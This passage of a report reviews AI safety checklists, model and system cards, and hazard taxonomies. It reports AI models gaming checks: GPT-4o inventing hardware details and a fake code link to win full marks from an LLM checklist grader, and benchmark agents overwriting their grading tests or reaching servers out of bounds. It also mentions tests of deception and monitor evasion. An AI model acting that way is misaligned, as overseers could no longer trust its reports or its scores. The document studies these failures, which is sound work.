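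The share of final papers with code rose from under 50% in 2018 to about 74% in 2019. Little of this rise can be credited to the checklist, because the organisers had tried an earlier version on the final papers of 2018. ICML, another large conference, had its own code policy and reached 67% in 2019, a year before it adapted the checklist. Researchers were also becoming more willing to share code in general.

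Some of the checklist answers were doubtful. About 40% of authors said they had supplied code with their first submission, but reviewers confirmed it for only 71.5% of those papers. Some reviewers may have overlooked the code, but the gap resembles one found in hospitals, where records overstated the use of surgical checklists. Only 34% of reviewers found the checklist answers useful for judging a paper, and Pineau and colleagues had no conclusive evidence that the programme had improved the papers.

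Submission is a good time for a checklist because reviewers can still reject the paper. But authors fill in the form themselves and have a reason to answer "yes". According to the 2024 guidelines, reviewers will view a "no" to the main reproducibility question unfavorably if the paper includes experiments, although authors will not lose marks for being honest about limitations.

### A language model that checks the answers

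By 2024 the NeurIPS checklist had 15 questions, and authors had to justify each answer. One covered safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse. That year Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues offered authors an assistant built on GPT-4, which they describe in *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024). For each question, the assistant compared the author's answer with the full paper, suggested improvements and gave a score. Only the authors saw the results.

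The assistant received 234 submissions and found something to improve in each, on between eight and 13 of the 15 questions. An author with a dozen warnings gets little help in deciding which ones matter. Of the 63 authors who answered surveys both before and after using it, 70% found it useful and 70% planned to make changes. But of the 52 survey responses that described problems, 20 said the assistant was inaccurate and 14 said it was too strict. In one case it mistook a thought experiment for a real one and asked for details of the set-up.

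Many of the changes were to the checklist answers rather than the research. Fourteen authors planned to write better justifications on the checklist, while six planned to add details about experiments, data or computing. In 40 cases, authors submitted the same paper twice, and more than half of the justifications they changed between submissions at least doubled in length. Goldberg and colleagues did not compare these papers with papers whose authors had no assistant, so they could not tell how much the assistant had improved the papers.

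They also tested whether authors could cheat. They gave another model, GPT-4o, the assistant's feedback and three attempts to rewrite the justifications, without letting it change the papers. Average scores rose on 14 of the 15 questions. In one case GPT-4o invented a description of the computer hardware, and in another a web link to non-existent code. The assistant gave both full marks, even though it had the whole paper to check them against. Newer models would probably make fewer such mistakes, but a cheating author could use a newer model too. A conference that relied on such a tool would need to check some answers independently, for instance by opening links and running code.

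### Errors in tests of AI agents

Developers use benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a scoring method, to judge what a model can do, including whether it has dangerous abilities. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents a checklist for benchmarks that test agents. The first part covers task validity, meaning that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability being tested. The second covers outcome validity, meaning that an attempt is scored as a success if and only if the agent succeeded. The third covers how openly the benchmark's developers report its weaknesses.

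Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had problems with task validity, seven with outcome validity, and all ten fell short on reporting. Some of the errors were very large.

| Benchmark | What agents do | Flaw | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench (airline tasks) | Serve airline customers | On deliberately impossible tasks, doing nothing counts as success | An agent that does nothing passes 38% of tasks |
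| SWE-Lancer | Do freelance programming | Agents can overwrite the tests that grade them | An agent can score 100% without solving anything |
| KernelBench | Write code for graphics chips | Tests vary the numbers but not the shape or memory layout of the data | Correct answers overstated by about 31 percentage points |
| OSWorld (browser tasks) | Operate a web browser | Real websites changed after the benchmark's release | One leading agent's score understated by 28 percentage points |

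The do-nothing agent beat a real agent built on GPT-4o, which managed 35% of the airline tasks.

The repair of CVE-Bench, a test of whether agents can attack websites, shows how a checklist item can lead to a discovery. In one kind of attack, the intruder tells a database to pause if a guess about its contents is right, and learns the answer from the delay. CVE-Bench counted the attack as successful if the pause command, SLEEP, appeared in the database's log, even if the database never ran it. Another item led the developers to run trial attacks, in which agents passed one type of task suspiciously often. The agents were directly contacting a server that only the hacked website should have been able to reach. Fixing these flaws reduced the overestimate of the agents' performance by 33 percentage points. Without the fixes, a company might have thought a model was far more dangerous than it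 was. An error like OSWorld's would be worse in a safety test, because it hides what a model can do.

Zhu and colleagues confirmed the flaws with experiments, so these findings don't depend on anyone's opinion of the checklist. It is less certain how much the checklist itself contributed, because they had drawn it up partly by studying the same benchmarks and their known faults, and they did not compare it with an expert review that used no list. In the code-review experiment, telling people to look for security flaws worked as well as giving them a list.

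Other researchers have begun to use the checklist. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) describes a benchmark for research agents and compares it with the checklist part by part. The benchmark's developers keep the agent away from the final test data and have a separate agent do the scoring. They say their main gap is the lack of a comparison with human researchers. This is a self-assessment, but outsiders can test much of it because the developers are releasing their code and data.

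Of the checklists described here, the benchmark checklist meets the most conditions behind successful checklists in medicine and engineering. The same mistakes recur across benchmarks, and developers can correct them before release. Developers also get quick feedback on the outcome that matters, for example by testing whether an agent that does nothing can pass. But nobody has the authority to stop a flawed benchmark from being published, and a sound benchmark can become flawed after release, as the OSWorld websites show.

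### Fairness checklists for products

Many organisations have published checklists meant to turn broad principles of AI ethics into practice. Most consist of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a process for assessing risks. In *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020) object that this format makes a complex decision look like simple compliance. For example, a team can truthfully answer "yes" even if its process is poor.

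Fairness is especially hard to turn into a checklist item because people disagree about what it means. It could mean that a bank's AI approves loans for equal shares of two groups, or that it makes mistakes about each group equally often. If the groups repay loans at different rates, the AI usually can't do both.

Madaio and colleagues designed a fairness checklist with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies. In 14 interviews, the researchers asked how practitioners already dealt with fairness and what they wanted from a checklist. In workshops, practitioners then marked items in a draft as easy or difficult and suggested changes. The draft covered six stages of a product's life, from the first idea to changes after launch, with six to 14 items at each. The items included defining fairness criteria and examining the data for possible problems.

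The interviews and workshops showed that work on fairness often depended on a few passionate individuals with no formal process to support them. Practitioners thought a checklist could strengthen these people's position, but only if it fitted the team's existing work and the company's culture supported it. Madaio and colleagues argue that the most useful result of a checklist may be a discussion that would not otherwise have happened. Their model is structural engineering, where checklists ensure that the people involved have met and talked about risks, including some that nobody could have listed in advance. They concede there is little research on how well those checklists work.

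The introductions and briefings in the surgical checklist serve a similar purpose. But a Michigan nurse could stop a doctor who skipped a step. A fairness checklist gives an engineer a reason to raise a problem but no power to delay the launch. Feedback is also slow, because unfair treatment may become visible only after many people have used the product.

Microsoft's *AI Fairness Checklist* is the published version of the original study's checklist. It warns that checking groups one at a time can hide harm to people who belong to several, such as older women of a particular race. A follow-up paper by Madaio, Chen and colleagues, *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, notes that general-purpose checklists can be too vague for a particular product, so teams have to adapt them. Adapting a list makes it more relevant but also lets a team drop the items that would slow it down. The original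 study did not test whether using its checklist made products fairer.

### A risk sheet for safety research

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) proposed a sheet of 15 questions about existential risk, the risk of permanently destroying humanity's long-term potential. Researchers complete the sheet for a single paper. The first eight questions cover how the work could make advanced AI safer, including which hazards it addresses and whether commercial pressure would discourage companies from using it. The next six cover whether the work improves safety more than it improves AI's general abilities, and one of them requires researchers to name a way their paper could make matters worse. In the last question, researchers can state any doubts.

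Hendrycks and Mazeika completed three example sheets. One covered a well-known method of training image classifiers to resist deliberately misleading inputs. They ticked the box for competitive pressure because the method makes classifiers less accurate on ordinary images and costs more. Another covered a set of text games that test whether agents behave morally, and in it they disclosed that the project had also made a general language model run faster.

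Later papers with completed sheets include *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022) and *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). Hendrycks co-authored both, so they are weak evidence that the sheet spread beyond its creators.

The completed sheets also differ in how much they reveal. WMDP tests whether models have knowledge useful for making weapons, and its sheet includes the risk that attackers could use the benchmark as a guide. The argument in the forecasting sheet is that better predictions would help institutions make decisions, lowering the risk of conflict and so slowing the use of AI as a weapon. Almost any AI paper could include a similar argument. In the format's defence, researchers who want to present their work as safety research will do so anyway, and a standard form at least gives critics a specific claim to attack.

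The organisers of the NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022 encouraged these analyses by offering $50,000 in prizes to researchers who adequately explained how their work related to existential risk. They required entrants to engage with existing arguments, which should have excluded the emptiest answers. But the prizes rewarded good explanations rather than reductions in risk.

Researchers can now measure part of what the sheet left to authors' judgement. *Safetywashing* (2024) examines whether scores on safety benchmarks rise simply because models become more capable. On WMDP, more capable models tend to score lower, because they tend to have more dangerous knowledge, which lowers the safety score. A developer therefore can't improve the score just by making a model more capable. This is stronger evidence than a ticked box, but it concerns the benchmark and is little help in judging whether a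 particular paper will reduce the risk.

### Bowman's list for a whole company

In *The Checklist* (2024), Sam Bowman, who led a safety research group at the AI company Anthropic, described what such a company would have to achieve. He divided the work into three periods. In the first, AI cannot yet replace people in every job they can do remotely. In the second it can, and in the third it is far more capable than people. He listed 19 goals for the first period and six for the second. He listed none for the third, because he hoped the company would no longer be making the major decisions by then.

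The goals include largely working out how to train early human-level AI to behave as intended, protecting models from theft, preparing safety cases, and being ready to halt development. The first goal is to keep up with the most advanced AI, on the grounds that a company that falls behind can do little useful safety research. A critic could reply that this goal adds to the race that makes the other goals urgent.

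Bowman's essay "The Checklist" works better as a research agenda, which people can use to notice neglected work, than as the kind of checklist that pilots and surgeons use. Its readers don't already know how to do every item, and nobody knows how to do some of them. It has no set moment for ticking items off, and Bowman wrote that nothing in it was a firm commitment by Anthropic.

Some items on Bowman's list have since moved forward. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the stricter safeguards that he had named as the next to prepare. Anthropic's pilot sabotage report that year was an early step towards the safety cases he wanted. He also hoped for widely trusted outside organisations that companies could defer to on safety decisions, and METR's review of the report went only part of the way towards that.

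The hardest item looks less likely to be finished in time. Bowman wrote that before AI becomes far more capable than people, developers must fully solve either alignment (making AI reliably act as intended) or a nearly equivalent problem. In 2025, Anthropic researchers wrote on the company's Alignment Science Blog that they would ideally understand alignment thoroughly before relying on models that might sabotage their work. They thought they were unlikely to reach that understanding in time, and even less likely to know if they had.

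The order of the items is also debatable. Bowman left protection against the most determined attacks by powerful states until the second period. But a model that greatly speeds up AI research would be worth stealing as soon as it existed, so the protection would have to be ready before that period began.

Bowman also proposed a test for written safety policies, which he named after Yann LeCun, an AI researcher known for dismissing fears of advanced AI. A policy passes if another company could adopt it, put someone in charge who thinks the risks are mostly nonsense, and still behave safely or at least fail in a way that is obvious to outsiders. Bowman meant the test for Anthropic's frontier safety framework. His own list would fail it, because a sceptical manager could declare alignment "largely solved" and nothing in the list would show that the manager was wrong.

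## Do model cards and system cards change what developers and users do?

Outsiders can challenge a company's safety claims more easily if it publishes the tests behind them. Developers publish these tests in short model cards and much longer system cards. Most leading developers of language models now publish one or the other, but many cover limits and risks poorly or not at all. Outside pressure has changed what companies disclose, at least for a time. In one small experiment, engineers with good documentation noticed ethical problems sooner. There is no good evidence yet that cards reduce harm or lead users to choose safer models.

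### What a model card contains

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that developers publish a model card with each trained model. The card is a record of one or two pages, divided into nine sections. They were responding to errors discovered only after companies had deployed models. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, had found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face, and she and other researchers then showed that such systems made far more errors on darker-skinned women.

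| Section | What the developer states |
|---|---|
| Model details | Who built the model, when, which version it is, and where to send questions |
| Intended use | The uses and users the developer had in mind, and uses to avoid |
| Factors | Groups of people, equipment or surroundings that may affect performance |
| Metrics | How the developer measured performance, and why in that way |
| Evaluation data | Which data the tests used, and why |
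| Training data | The same details for the training data, where the developer can share them |
| Quantitative analyses | Test results for each group and for combinations of groups |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, foreseeable risks and what the developer did about them |
| Caveats and recommendations | Anything else that users should know |

Results for separate groups matter because an average can hide a failure. Suppose a face detector is right for 882 of 900 lighter-skinned people and 68 of 100 darker-skinned people. Its overall accuracy is 95%, but it is wrong for almost a third of the darker-skinned people. Mitchell and colleagues also wanted results for combinations of groups, and cited a failed lawsuit against General Motors in 1976. The judges saw that the company hired women and Black people, but missed that the women were all white and the Black workers were all men.

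*Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), by Timnit Gebru and colleagues, is a companion proposal for documenting data. It borrows the idea from electronics, where manufacturers supply a datasheet with each component. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) lists the seven areas that a datasheet's questions cover: why the dataset was created, what it contains, how it was collected, how it was cleaned and labelled, what it is for, how it is distributed, and who maintains it.

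### From model card to system card

A language model usually reaches the public with filters, monitoring and tools around it, and these affect its safety as much as the model does. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic released one model in two forms, and its *System Card* (2026) describes both. Claude Fable 5.1 has extra safeguards that block some tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5.1 has a different level of safeguards. Developers use the terms "model card" and "system card" loosely, and many model cards also discuss the whole system, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes.

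The documents also vary widely in length. *Model cards...collect 'em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) covers 22 recent model and system cards. The system cards averaged about 30,700 words, which takes about two hours to read at 250 words a minute.

Mitchell and colleagues hoped that many kinds of people would read a model card, from programmers choosing a model to people affected by its decisions. In practice, a system card is mostly for researchers, officials, journalists and rival companies, and it is mainly meant to explain why the developer considered the release acceptable. A hospital choosing a model to summarise patients' notes may find little in it about that use.

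A longer document may not cover everything in the short one. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic's "lengthy" card for the June 2026 Claude models omitted their size, architecture, training data and training methods. Mitchell and colleagues had allowed for such omissions, saying that companies need not reveal proprietary techniques and might be unable to describe their training data.

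### How much developers fill in

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) is the largest study of model cards. It covers Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. In October 2022, 32,111 of the site's 74,970 models (43%) had a card, and these models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. But most cards were short, averaging 191 words, and developers had left out many of the sections a cautious user would need.

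| Section | Share of all cards that include it | Share of the 100 most downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15% | 47% |
| Citation | 14% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2% | 9% |

Liang and colleagues found the sections by searching for keywords, so they may have missed limits that a developer described in unusual words. Even a completed section may contain little useful information. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 89% of the limitations sections contained a disclaimer, such as a warning that the model was not for production use. Such a disclaimer may protect the developer more than it helps a user who wants to know when the model fails.

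Later studies of Hugging Face found similar gaps. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 cards. More than 90% covered the model's architecture and how the developer had measured its performance, but only about 60% mentioned uses to avoid. The figure for performance is far higher than Liang's 15%, but the two studies chose and scored cards differently, so the difference is weak evidence of improvement. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) examined about 97,500 AI bills of materials (machine-readable lists of a model's components and properties) that software had generated from Hugging Face pages. The required technical fields were consistently present, but intended use, limitations and safety risks were often missing.

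*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 large companies out of 100, giving one point for each item of information a company disclosed adequately. The average score was 40.7, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, which matters because a model can score well on questions it has already seen.

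The fall is partly due to changes in scoring. Stanford CRFM, the research centre that publishes the index, changed the items in 2025 and made several of them harder to satisfy. It also added companies, including the two that came last. But the new companies can't explain the whole fall, because Meta lost 29 points, Mistral 37 and OpenAI 14. Some companies also stopped disclosing information. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy used for its model, but in 2025 it didn't.

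*The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) found that developers of AI agents shared ample information about their agents' abilities and uses but little about how they manage risk. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which covers 30 widely used agents, found that most developers still shared little about safety and evaluations.

### Late and missing cards

Some developers have released major models without a card, or published the card only later. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a short card in August. According to Campsie and colleagues, Grok 4.6 was the first Grok model with extensive documentation.

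*Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026) describes a check of public documents for 14 widely used image and video generators. Several, including Midjourney and Grok Imagine, had no model card or system card. Among those with cards, only OpenAI's Sora models had sections on child safety and child sexual abuse material. The researchers point out that a company may have safeguards it has not documented, but parents and regulators then have no way to know about them.

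A card published after the model's release is still useful to later users and critics. But it can't inform people who adopt the model on its first day, and by then a missing test can no longer delay the release.

### Effects on developers and users

The best evidence that outside pressure changes disclosure comes from the 2024 edition of the transparency index. In 2023, its researchers scored companies only on information already public, and the average score was 37. In 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, and 14 did. The researchers then spent months discussing the gaps with company staff. Companies published new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 items, and some set up internal procedures for preparing the reports. Scores dropped in 2025, when some key companies did not submit reports. Wan and colleagues found that companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably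 higher, so the index partly measures how much effort a company puts into reporting.

Liang and colleagues tested the effect on users. A Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had sparse cards or none, spending about 40 minutes on each. The researchers compared weekly downloads over the three weeks before and after with those of 92 similar models that received no new card. They measured the effect as

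(T₂ − T₁) − (C₂ − C₁),

where T and C are average downloads of the models with and without new cards, each scaled to that model's earlier level, and 1 and 2 mark the periods before and after. Subtracting the second bracket removes changes that affected both groups, such as a general growth in downloads.

The researchers added the cards in two batches a week apart. In the first batch, of 26 models, downloads rose by 2.2%, against 2.4% in the comparison group, so the cards had no visible effect. In the second batch, of 16 models, downloads rose by 29% (95% confidence interval 11% to 47%), while the comparison group showed no significant change. Liang and colleagues suggest that American Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the first batch, but with so few models, chance is at least as good an explanation for the difference. The holiday fell within three weeks of both uploads, and the comparison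 group should have removed much of its influence.

Downloads are also a poor measure of safety. Mitchell and colleagues wanted cards to discourage people from using models in unsuitable settings, and a card that did this well might reduce downloads. A better experiment would have people choose from several models for a given task, and test whether those shown full cards chose a suitable model more often.

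Karen Boyd came closer to measuring behaviour in *Datasheets for datasets help ML engineers notice and understand ethical issues in training data* (2021). She asked 23 participants to think aloud while they worked on a problem with a deliberately troubling dataset. The 11 who had a datasheet consulted it, and they raised ethical issues earlier and more often than the other 12. This is encouraging, but the group was small, and people who mention a problem may not fix it. A simple reminder to look for ethical problems might also have worked, as a reminder about security did in the code-review experiment.

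Other researchers have tried to get developers to write better cards. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) found a substantial gap between the proposed card and the cards that developers publish. Bhat and colleagues built DocML, a tool that prompts data scientists to complete missing sections, especially those on ethics, while they develop a model. It also helps them trace documentation back to the code. A laboratory study suggested that the tool improves documentation, though people at work can ignore such prompts more easily than study participants can.

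Automated tools can fill in a section without any prompting. Liang and colleagues found that about 85% of the environmental sections on Hugging Face came from tools that train a model and write part of its card. Automation works for figures that software can measure, such as estimated carbon emissions. It is much less suited to explaining where a model might do harm, because someone has to think about the people who will use it. *Ethics Sheets for AI Tasks* (2021) says that such thinking is arguably more valuable before a team builds a system, when the team can still decide not to build it, than in a document written afterwards.

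### A system card from September 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 3 September, shows what these documents now contain. It begins with the model's training and its use inside OpenAI, then covers harmful requests, jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's safeguards), prompt injection, health advice and false statements. The alignment section covers tests of whether Astra obeys restrictions, deceives users about its coding, or behaves differently when it may be under evaluation. The monitorability section covers how well monitors can detect misbehaviour, including when a model tries to evade them. The last major part covers dangerous capabilities. The card devotes about 50 pages to alignment and monitorability and about one to data and training.

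Outsiders can check some of this. OpenAI has published HealthBench, one of the tests of health advice, so a researcher with access to Astra can rerun it, though the score may vary with the settings. Britain's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, ran some of the alignment tests. Readers can't easily repeat those tests, but they don't have to rely entirely on OpenAI's staff.

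Other claims depend on data that only OpenAI holds. In its safety overview, OpenAI reports that in a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as Sol, another OpenAI model. This could mean that Astra misbehaves less, or that the monitoring misses more of what it does. Someone would need the task records to find out which. Repeating a test might not settle this either, because models can sometimes recognise a test and behave differently, as Campsie and colleagues note.

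Comparing cards from different companies is harder still, because developers choose different tests or run the same test with different tools and settings. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes bringing published results together in one format. But it can't include tests that a developer never reported, and readers must still judge whether a score is good enough for their purpose.

### STREAM and other proposals for fuller reports

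STREAM is a proposed standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. In *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), McCaslin and colleagues list 28 criteria in six categories, with examples of what they consider excellent reporting. The criteria cover, for example, how a test relates to a real attack, how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's abilities, and how well human experts do on the same questions. Without such details, a score of 60% could mean that a model is nearly as good as an expert or that the questions were easy. Developers can use the criteria as a checklist, and outsiders can use them to grade a published report.

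*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied the STREAM reporting standard to the spring 2025 reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each report included useful details that the others lacked, but all three were weak on sample test questions and on the exact conditions in which testers ran the model. The reports came out before STREAM, so they provide a baseline but can't show whether the standard improves reporting. STREAM can't require complete openness, because some test questions about weapons would be dangerous to publish.

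Other developers modify models that anyone can download, and may weaken the safety training that the original card describes. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a safety card that records which earlier models contributed to a new one, including any that supplied training examples or feedback, and what safety training the new model's developer applied. This would help a company trace an inherited flaw if every developer in the chain filled in the card truthfully.

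### Accountability or the appearance of openness?

Supporters of disclosure argue that it gives outsiders something to hold developers to, and an episode from June 2026 supports them. The first version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 disclosed a safeguard that made Claude less effective at helping people develop advanced language models. Unlike the safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, this one would be invisible to users. A reader quoted the passage in an online discussion of the *System Card* on launch day. Two days later, Anthropic changed how the safeguard behaved and revised the card. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that readers' reactions contributed to the change. Without the card, users might have struggled to discover the safeguard.

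The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, has also used system cards to accuse OpenAI of breaking a promise, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). In May 2026 OpenAI had promised to give each new model one of three risk tiers in each of four areas: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The system cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra did not include these tiers. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with California's law, which requires large developers to follow their published policies. It had assessed the models under a different framework, but the Midas Project says that framework does not cover loss of control.

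Anyone could check this complaint by reading the documents. The complaint also gives companies a reason to be vague, because a developer that promises less is harder to accuse.

The case against relying on disclosure is that a company can look open without revealing what matters most. The 2025 index covered five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and all five scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that big companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one. The index also measures disclosure rather than safety, so a company could score well by fully describing poor safeguards. A company that publishes an embarrassing test result invites bad press, which it could have avoided by not running the test.

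Another difficulty is that few people have time to read long reports. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out 75 days after the one for Astra. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, whose reviews of such cards can be as long as a book, now concentrates on what is new. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, his review of Anthropic's November card, Mowshowitz (2026) headed one section "We Are Being Gaslit Here About Autonomy Threat Model 2". He could make this complaint because Anthropic had published its reasoning, but most users will never read the card or the review. Where disclosure seems to have changed something, someone outside the company had read the details and raised the problem publicly.

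Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), which assesses 13 developers, warns that new laws and voluntary commitments increasingly direct some disclosures to officials in private. Officials can examine evidence that would be dangerous or commercially damaging to publish, but the public then has to trust them to notice what is missing.

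## What do hazard taxonomies do for AI safety?

Hazard taxonomies list what a safety report could cover, and readers need such a list to notice what a report leaves out. Taxonomies affect practice most clearly when a benchmark adopts their categories, because developers then train and filter their models to do well on each one. They are less reliable for counting incidents, since even experts often disagree about how to classify the same case. When AI agents broke into outside organisations' systems during tests in 2026, most of the main taxonomies already had a category that roughly fitted, so missing categories were not the main problem.

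### Names, gaps and counts

People who write about AI risk often use one word for different problems. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "privacy", which can mean that a model doesn't leak personal details from its training data, or that people are free from government surveillance. A filter that stops the leaks doesn't prevent the surveillance. Thoughtworks, a software consultancy, reports in *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) that teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks or treat them as a formality.

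A taxonomy can also reveal gaps in testing. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to compare 194,955 questions from six popular benchmarks with the abilities and tendencies listed in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned false statements and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. None of the questions tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or do AI research alone. This gives regulators a good reason not to accept general benchmark scores as proof of safety. It doesn't show that nobody tests for these dangers, because the benchmarks were mostly general tests of knowledge, reasoning and bias, and developers use separate tests for dangerous abilities. Google DeepMind, for example, uses 16 tests related to scheming.

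Categories also determine what goes uncounted, as Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star argued in *Sorting Things Out* (1999). In one of their cases, nurses in Iowa developed a classification of nursing work, partly because hospital records left out much of what they did. Work without a category is hard to count, and managers can easily cut it.

Something similar happened with responses to AI incidents. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj et al., 2026) used a language model to label the responses described in thousands of news articles. It started with an MIT taxonomy of ways to reduce AI risk and added four categories, including one for legal action and one for avoidance and denial. Between 37% and 42% of the labels in three incident databases fell into the new categories. There was little reason to include denial in a taxonomy of ways to reduce risk, but using that taxonomy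 alone to count companies' responses to incidents would have made the companies look more constructive than they were.

### How the main taxonomies are built

To build the MIT AI Risk Repository, Slattery and colleagues searched for published frameworks, copied out the risks in each, and tried to sort them into an existing set of categories. When risks didn't fit, they changed the categories and tried again. The March 2026 version contains 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks, in seven domains and 24 subdomains. A separate scheme records whether a person or an AI system causes the risk, whether the outcome is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after deployment. The repository can't include a risk that no framework has described, and it doesn't estimate how likely or serious each risk is.

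MITRE ATLAS is a companion to ATT&CK that covers techniques for attacking AI systems, drawn from real attacks and from research. Since September 2025 it has labelled each technique by strength of evidence. "Feasible", for example, means that a technique has worked in a research setting (MITRE ATLAS, *Updates*, 2025). ATLAS had 66 techniques in September 2025. The May 2026 release has about 101, grouped under 16 tactics, according to *MITRE ATLAS*, a guide by the training company CyberDefenders. MITRE (2026) is also developing software that defenders can use to rehearse attacks such as prompt injection against a company chatbot.

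OWASP publishes a Top 10 list of risks for applications built on language models, whose 2025 edition starts with prompt injection, and a separate Top 10 for agents. Both rely more on practitioners' proposals and votes than OWASP's web list does, because there is less test data on AI applications.

The American standards agency NIST takes its categories from research on attacks. Its *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) classifies an attack by the type of AI system, the stage at which the attacker acts, and the attacker's goals, access and knowledge. For instance, planting false examples in training data is a poisoning attack, while altering an image to fool a trained classifier is an evasion attack.

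Microsoft's *Taxonomy of Failure Modes in Agentic AI Systems* (2025) lists 27 failures and separates those new to AI agents from older ones that agents make worse. Microsoft started from failures that its red team, the staff who attack its products to find weaknesses, had seen in agents, and then consulted outside practitioners.

Slattery and colleagues found that the average published framework covered eight of their 24 subdomains, with a range from one to 20, so two frameworks may have few in common. Over 75% covered the safety and failures of AI systems, but only 7% covered risks from several AI systems interacting. The researchers had excluded frameworks about a single kind of risk, so specialised lists don't explain the low average. A company that treats one published framework as complete will therefore usually miss most of the subdomains.

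### From hazard category to safety grade

AILuminate, a safety benchmark for chatbots, shows how hazard categories spread into products. MLCommons, the non-profit association that produces it, has a working group on AI risk that includes people from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Developers therefore help write the categories MLCommons uses to grade their products.

Meta's Llama Guard is a model that checks a chatbot's inputs and replies for unsafe content. According to *Llama Guard* (2023), building such a filter requires a taxonomy of risks, because "these become the classes of a classifier". Its developers wrote their own because there was no standard one. The next April, MLCommons published 13 hazard categories, with tests for seven of them, in *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024). *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that by July,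 Meta had trained Llama Guard 3 on all 13.

Others have adapted the categories. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) describes a small filter that groups 12 MLCommons hazards into seven classes so that each has enough training examples. The filter leaves out elections and disinformation because that part of the standard is still changing. *SalamahBench* (2026) relabels existing safety tests to match the MLCommons categories, for Arabic models. Items that don't fit, such as profanity, go under "Others (harm)".

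Version 1.0 of AILuminate covers 12 hazards, including violent crimes, self-harm, privacy and specialised advice. The official test has 12,000 prompts, 1,000 for each hazard (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, *AILuminate*, 2025). A group of language models judges whether each reply breaks the written rules. MLCommons then grades the system by comparing its number of violations with that of a reference system. "Good" means between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many, and "Poor" means more than three times as many. "Excellent" means that fewer than 0.1% of replies break the rules.

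MLCommons wants developers to reduce these hazards without tailoring their models to the test, so it keeps the official prompts and the exact judging models secret. A developer with access to the judging models could use them to filter a chatbot's responses and get a perfect score even if the chatbot was not perfectly safe.

MLCommons's rules are public, so developers can optimise for them. Advice on medical, legal, financial or electoral matters passes if it includes a disclaimer, whether or not it is correct. A chatbot could therefore pass after recommending a dangerous dose and telling the user to consult a doctor, but fail after giving the correct dose without a disclaimer. MLCommons may have chosen this rule because it is easy to apply consistently.

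Each test conversation has one prompt and one reply, so MLCommons also left out bias and other hazards that need a longer exchange. The grades measure safety in fairly ordinary use. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), several leading models were rated "Good" or "Very Good", but every model tested did worse against jailbreaks.

The MLCommons categories have thus changed what developers build, which most written guidance has not done. It is not known whether users come to less harm as a result, and Ghosh and colleagues note that the taxonomy was not developed to assess the risk of actual harm.

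Shared hazard categories do not make two tests comparable. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) sorts benchmarks by ten kinds of risk and, separately, by test method. Benchmarks differ in both risk and method at once, which helps explain why they give contradictory results about which agents are safer.

### Do people classify the same incident alike?

Counts by category mean little if two people would put the same incident in different places. Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa,

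κ = (p − c) / (1 − c),

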